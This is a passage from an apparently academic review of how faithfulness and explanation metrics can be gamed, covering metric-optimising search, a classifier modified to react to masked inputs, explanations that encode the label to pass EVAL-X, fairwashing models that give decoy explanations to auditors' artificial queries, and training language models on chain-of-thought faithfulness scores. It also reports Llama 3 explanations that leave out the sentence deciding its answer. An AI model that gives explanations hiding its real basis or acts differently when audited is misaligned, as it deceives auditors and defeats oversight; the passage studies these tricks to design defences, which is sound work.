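A researcher can do the same search by hand without intending to, by trying a few settings and keeping the one where their new method does well. Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the explainers across many settings. In the digit example, the average rank over the two settings would be 1.5 for gradients, 2 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 2.5 for SHAP. Averaging reduces the effect of a single lucky setting, but the researcher still chooses which settings to include.

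A field can also select systems by a score. Schuff and colleagues studied the question-answering leaderboard over successive 12-month periods and found that the correlation between its ranking score and people's ratings fell from moderately positive to slightly negative for some ratings. They interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law. The evidence is weak, though, because they had ratings for only ten real systems, with just a few in each period.

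### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

A metric can remain useful when someone optimises for it. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, asked why researchers invent explainers and then score them on comprehensiveness and ERASER sufficiency, instead of searching directly for the explanation with the best scores. Their program leaves the classifier unchanged and ranks the words of a sentence one at a time, keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On sentences from film reviews, it scored 0.74 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.68 for LIME, the next best explainer, and ran slightly faster.

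The explanations also did well on most tests that the search had not targeted. Removing words in the order the explanations ranked them changed the classifier's decision after 25% of the words on average, compared with 28% for LIME. Zhou and Shah then trained classifiers on altered reviews in which only words they had inserted or substituted could predict the label. When they inserted one word, the search always ranked it first, as LIME did. When they added a whole sentence to the reviews of one class, the search's top words included 92% of the added words, against 84% for LIME. When they added sentences to both classes, the search did slightly worse than the best explainers (67% against 72%).

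This is good evidence that people can optimise explanations for these two metrics without making them worthless. The search could exploit only the classifier's real responses to shortened text, and those responses contain information about which words matter. Someone who can also change the classifier has more ways to raise the score.

### Raising the score by changing the model

In 2023, Hsia and colleagues modified a classifier of film reviews to respond differently when words were masked, without changing its predictions on ordinary reviews or the words that explainers highlighted. This was possible because masked reviews are easy to distinguish from ordinary ones. When the highlighted words were masked, the modified model's average confidence in its original prediction fell below 5%, compared with 78% for the unmodified model. The table shows the effect on comprehensiveness.

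| Highlights | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the highlighted words stayed the same. Random highlights scored higher on the modified model than any real method did on the original. ERASER sufficiency changed little for the real methods, because the original model was already 86% confident when given only the highlighted words. On a set of yes-or-no questions, however, both measures improved, and their total for LIME reached 1.00, the maximum.

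Removing the highlighted words lowers the modified model's confidence because it leaves a gap in the text, whatever the missing words meant. This is why random highlights score so well. The new scores are arguably accurate, but only in the sense that the drop in confidence is real.

### Explanations that encode the label

EVAL-X uses its own network, so it does not depend on how the original model treats masked inputs. Jethani and colleagues built it to detect explanations that encode the label, but Hsia and colleagues showed that such explanations can still get top scores. Their explainer used only the predicted label, highlighting the words in a review that were most typical of that label. If the classifier called a review positive for some odd reason, the explainer might still highlight the word "brilliant".

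With ten highlighted words, the EVAL-X network was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier itself. Hsia and colleagues count only a larger drop as a sign of encoding, so these explanations passed. The network's accuracy was 92.4% with 100 words and 77.6% with five, and the drop with five would have counted as a sign of encoding. But someone with access to the EVAL-X network could match the classifier's accuracy with a single well-chosen word.

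Puli et al. partly defend EVAL-X, using a different definition of encoding. They say an explanation encodes the label if the choice of features reveals something about the label that the features' values do not, and they prove that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes the label in this sense. Their proof applies to a score based on the probability given to the correct label, while Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and a related ranking score, so the two results are compatible. The proof also doesn't limit the explanation's length, although people usually want short explanations.

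Limiting the size of an explanation can lead an explainer to use a hidden code, as an experiment with pictures shows. Each picture had four patches, and the colour on the left determined which of two animal photographs on the right decided the label. The best explanation names both the colour and the relevant photograph, and its EVAL-X score was −0.34, where higher is better. An explanation that named only the relevant photograph scored −0.41. It contains a hidden code because the colour determines which photograph it names, but it doesn't show the colour. An explanation that always named the same photograph has no hidden code, but it scored only −0.61. Jethani and colleagues had designed the explainer REAL-X to avoid such codes, but when Puli et al. limited it to one patch, it learned the explanation that hides the colour for every picture.

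Puli et al. therefore subtract a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (extra information in the choice of features)

With α = 20, the score of the explanation that hides the colour dropped to −0.87, below the −0.61 of the one that always names the same photograph. But the evaluator must use trained models to estimate the extra information, and a poor estimate could penalise an honest explanation or fail to detect a code. *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that retraining the model after removing features is no safer, because the positions of the gaps can also encode the label.

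Explanations can encode a label even if nobody has optimised them. Puli et al. tested Llama 3 on reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model's explanation named the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

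### A provider with something to hide

Fairwashing means presenting explanations that hide a model's use of a protected attribute. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a provider who wants to deploy a biased model but has to let regulators query it. The model decides real cases by race or gender alone, but it uses a harmless decoy feature on artificial records like those that LIME and SHAP generate, so regulators get explanations based on the decoy.

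Rawal and colleagues used these models to test three metrics on German loan applications, criminal records from Florida (the COMPAS dataset) and data on crime in American communities. They wrote correct explanations that named the protected feature as most important, and false ones that named a decoy. A metric passed a comparison if it scored the correct explanations higher on average. In ten comparisons, PGI failed three times, PGU failed seven times and AXE never failed.

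PGI did even worse than this suggests, because in two of the comparisons it passed, explanations that named another irrelevant feature scored more than ten times as high as the correct ones. Some of PGU's failures were very narrow, such as 0.481 against 0.479. AXE's margins were wide, with correct explanations always scoring at least 0.95 and decoys never above 0.77. But the test included no attempt to fool AXE, and AXE had a built-in advantage because these models behave abnormally only on artificial records, which it never uses.

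The decoys were also easy for AXE to reject. For the criminal records and the community data, Slack and colleagues invented features uncorrelated with race. For the loans, they used an existing feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. It scored 0.68 and 0.69 on AXE. Always guessing "male" would score about the same, since 69% of the applicants were men, so the feature probably revealed little about gender. The decoys for the criminal records scored 0.73 to 0.76, which is puzzling because about 51% of the defendants were African-American, so a feature unrelated to race should predict the model's decisions only about half the time.

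The test therefore did not cover decoys chosen because they closely track the protected feature, which a dishonest provider would prefer. Suppose a lender's model approves all men and refuses all women, and the lender names occupation as the reason. If occupation matches sex for 90% of applicants, "occupation" scores about 0.9 on AXE and "sex" scores 1.0. An auditor who can score both will see the difference, but one who has only the lender's explanation may find 0.9 reassuring. If the data does not record sex, the auditor cannot score the correct explanation.

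### Training language models to score well

Developers may also train language models to write reasoning that scores well on faithfulness metrics. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (May 2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues tested whether improving one metric improves the others. They had a model write several chains of thought for each question and scored them with one metric. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and measured the result with every metric.

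Four of the metrics measure how editing the reasoning affects the answer. If the reasoning is faithful, cutting it short, inserting a mistake or replacing it with filler should make the original answer less likely, but paraphrasing it should make no difference. Another metric measures whether the answer changes when the model is made to unlearn the knowledge behind each step. The table shows how often training on one metric improved another, across three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

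| Metric used in training | Metric measured | Questions | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Other editing metrics | Science | 45 of 72 |
| Editing | Other editing metrics | Logic | 51 of 72 |
| Editing | Unlearning | Both | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Editing and CC-SHAP | Science | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | Editing and CC-SHAP | Logic | 23 of 25 |

Of the 72 other scores, 45 improved. About 36 would have improved if they had moved at random, so this is weak evidence that the editing metrics measure the same thing. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because the model learned to change its answer whenever anyone altered its reasoning. Gains from training on unlearning carried over to other scores more reliably, and Sun and colleagues recommend it as the better training target.

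Scores that rise together do not prove that the reasoning became more faithful, and Sun and colleagues do not claim to have validated the metrics. Three of the editing metrics give higher scores when the answer's probability falls further, so training that made the model more confident when its reasoning was intact could raise all three. The training was also mild, since it only chose among texts the model had already written, and the average gain was 0.013 to 0.020. Stronger optimisation might make the metrics diverge further.

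### What each defence assumes about the provider

Using several metrics protects against gaming if no single trick raises them all. The model that Hsia and colleagues modified could raise both ERASER measures because both use masked inputs. It is harder to raise metrics that require opposite reactions. When Sun and colleagues merged two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on shortened reasoning and the other on filler, the scores on those metrics rose from 0.12 and 0.15 to 0.38. The paraphrasing score moved from −0.02 to −0.04, slightly further from the ideal of zero, and an evaluator who had not measured it would have missed this decline.

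Keeping a metric secret works only if the provider cannot guess it. Hsia and colleagues tested whether they could pass EVAL-X without access to its network. They trained four approximations of the network and chose words by combining their votes. Their explanations passed when they included 50 or more words. The leaderboard that Schuff and colleagues studied kept its test questions secret, but developers knew the scoring formula and could still optimise for it.

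Changing the metric regularly may protect the scores better, if the provider cannot adapt in time. Hsia and colleagues had to train a separate detector of masked inputs for each combination of classifier and explainer, so a new way of removing words might have stopped their method from working for a while. But an evaluator who can change the metric privately can also choose the version that favours a preferred explainer. To prevent this, the evaluator could publish a list of acceptable versions and draw one at random after the provider has handed over the model.

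If explanations are checked only on real inputs, a provider gains nothing by treating artificial ones differently. The check still depends on the provider's records being genuine, and on the provider not picking whichever correlated feature predicts each decision. Explainer D picks features this way, and a larger file of records would not expose it.

An auditor who can query the lender's model could easily expose D by switching the feature it names, because this changes the decision for only 100 of the 1,000 applicants. This test assumes that the model treats the auditor's queries like real applications. The models built by Slack and colleagues treat queries differently when they look artificial. Auditors can reduce the risk that the model singles out their queries by submitting realistic records through the same channel as ordinary customers.

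An auditor who has the model's weights can run any test without the lender seeing the queries, but the results are only informative if the lender handed over the model it really uses. The auditor can check this by running the model on past applicants and comparing its outputs with the lender's decisions. A dishonest lender could prepare a substitute that matches all of its past decisions, so the auditor should also compare decisions on people who apply after the handover.
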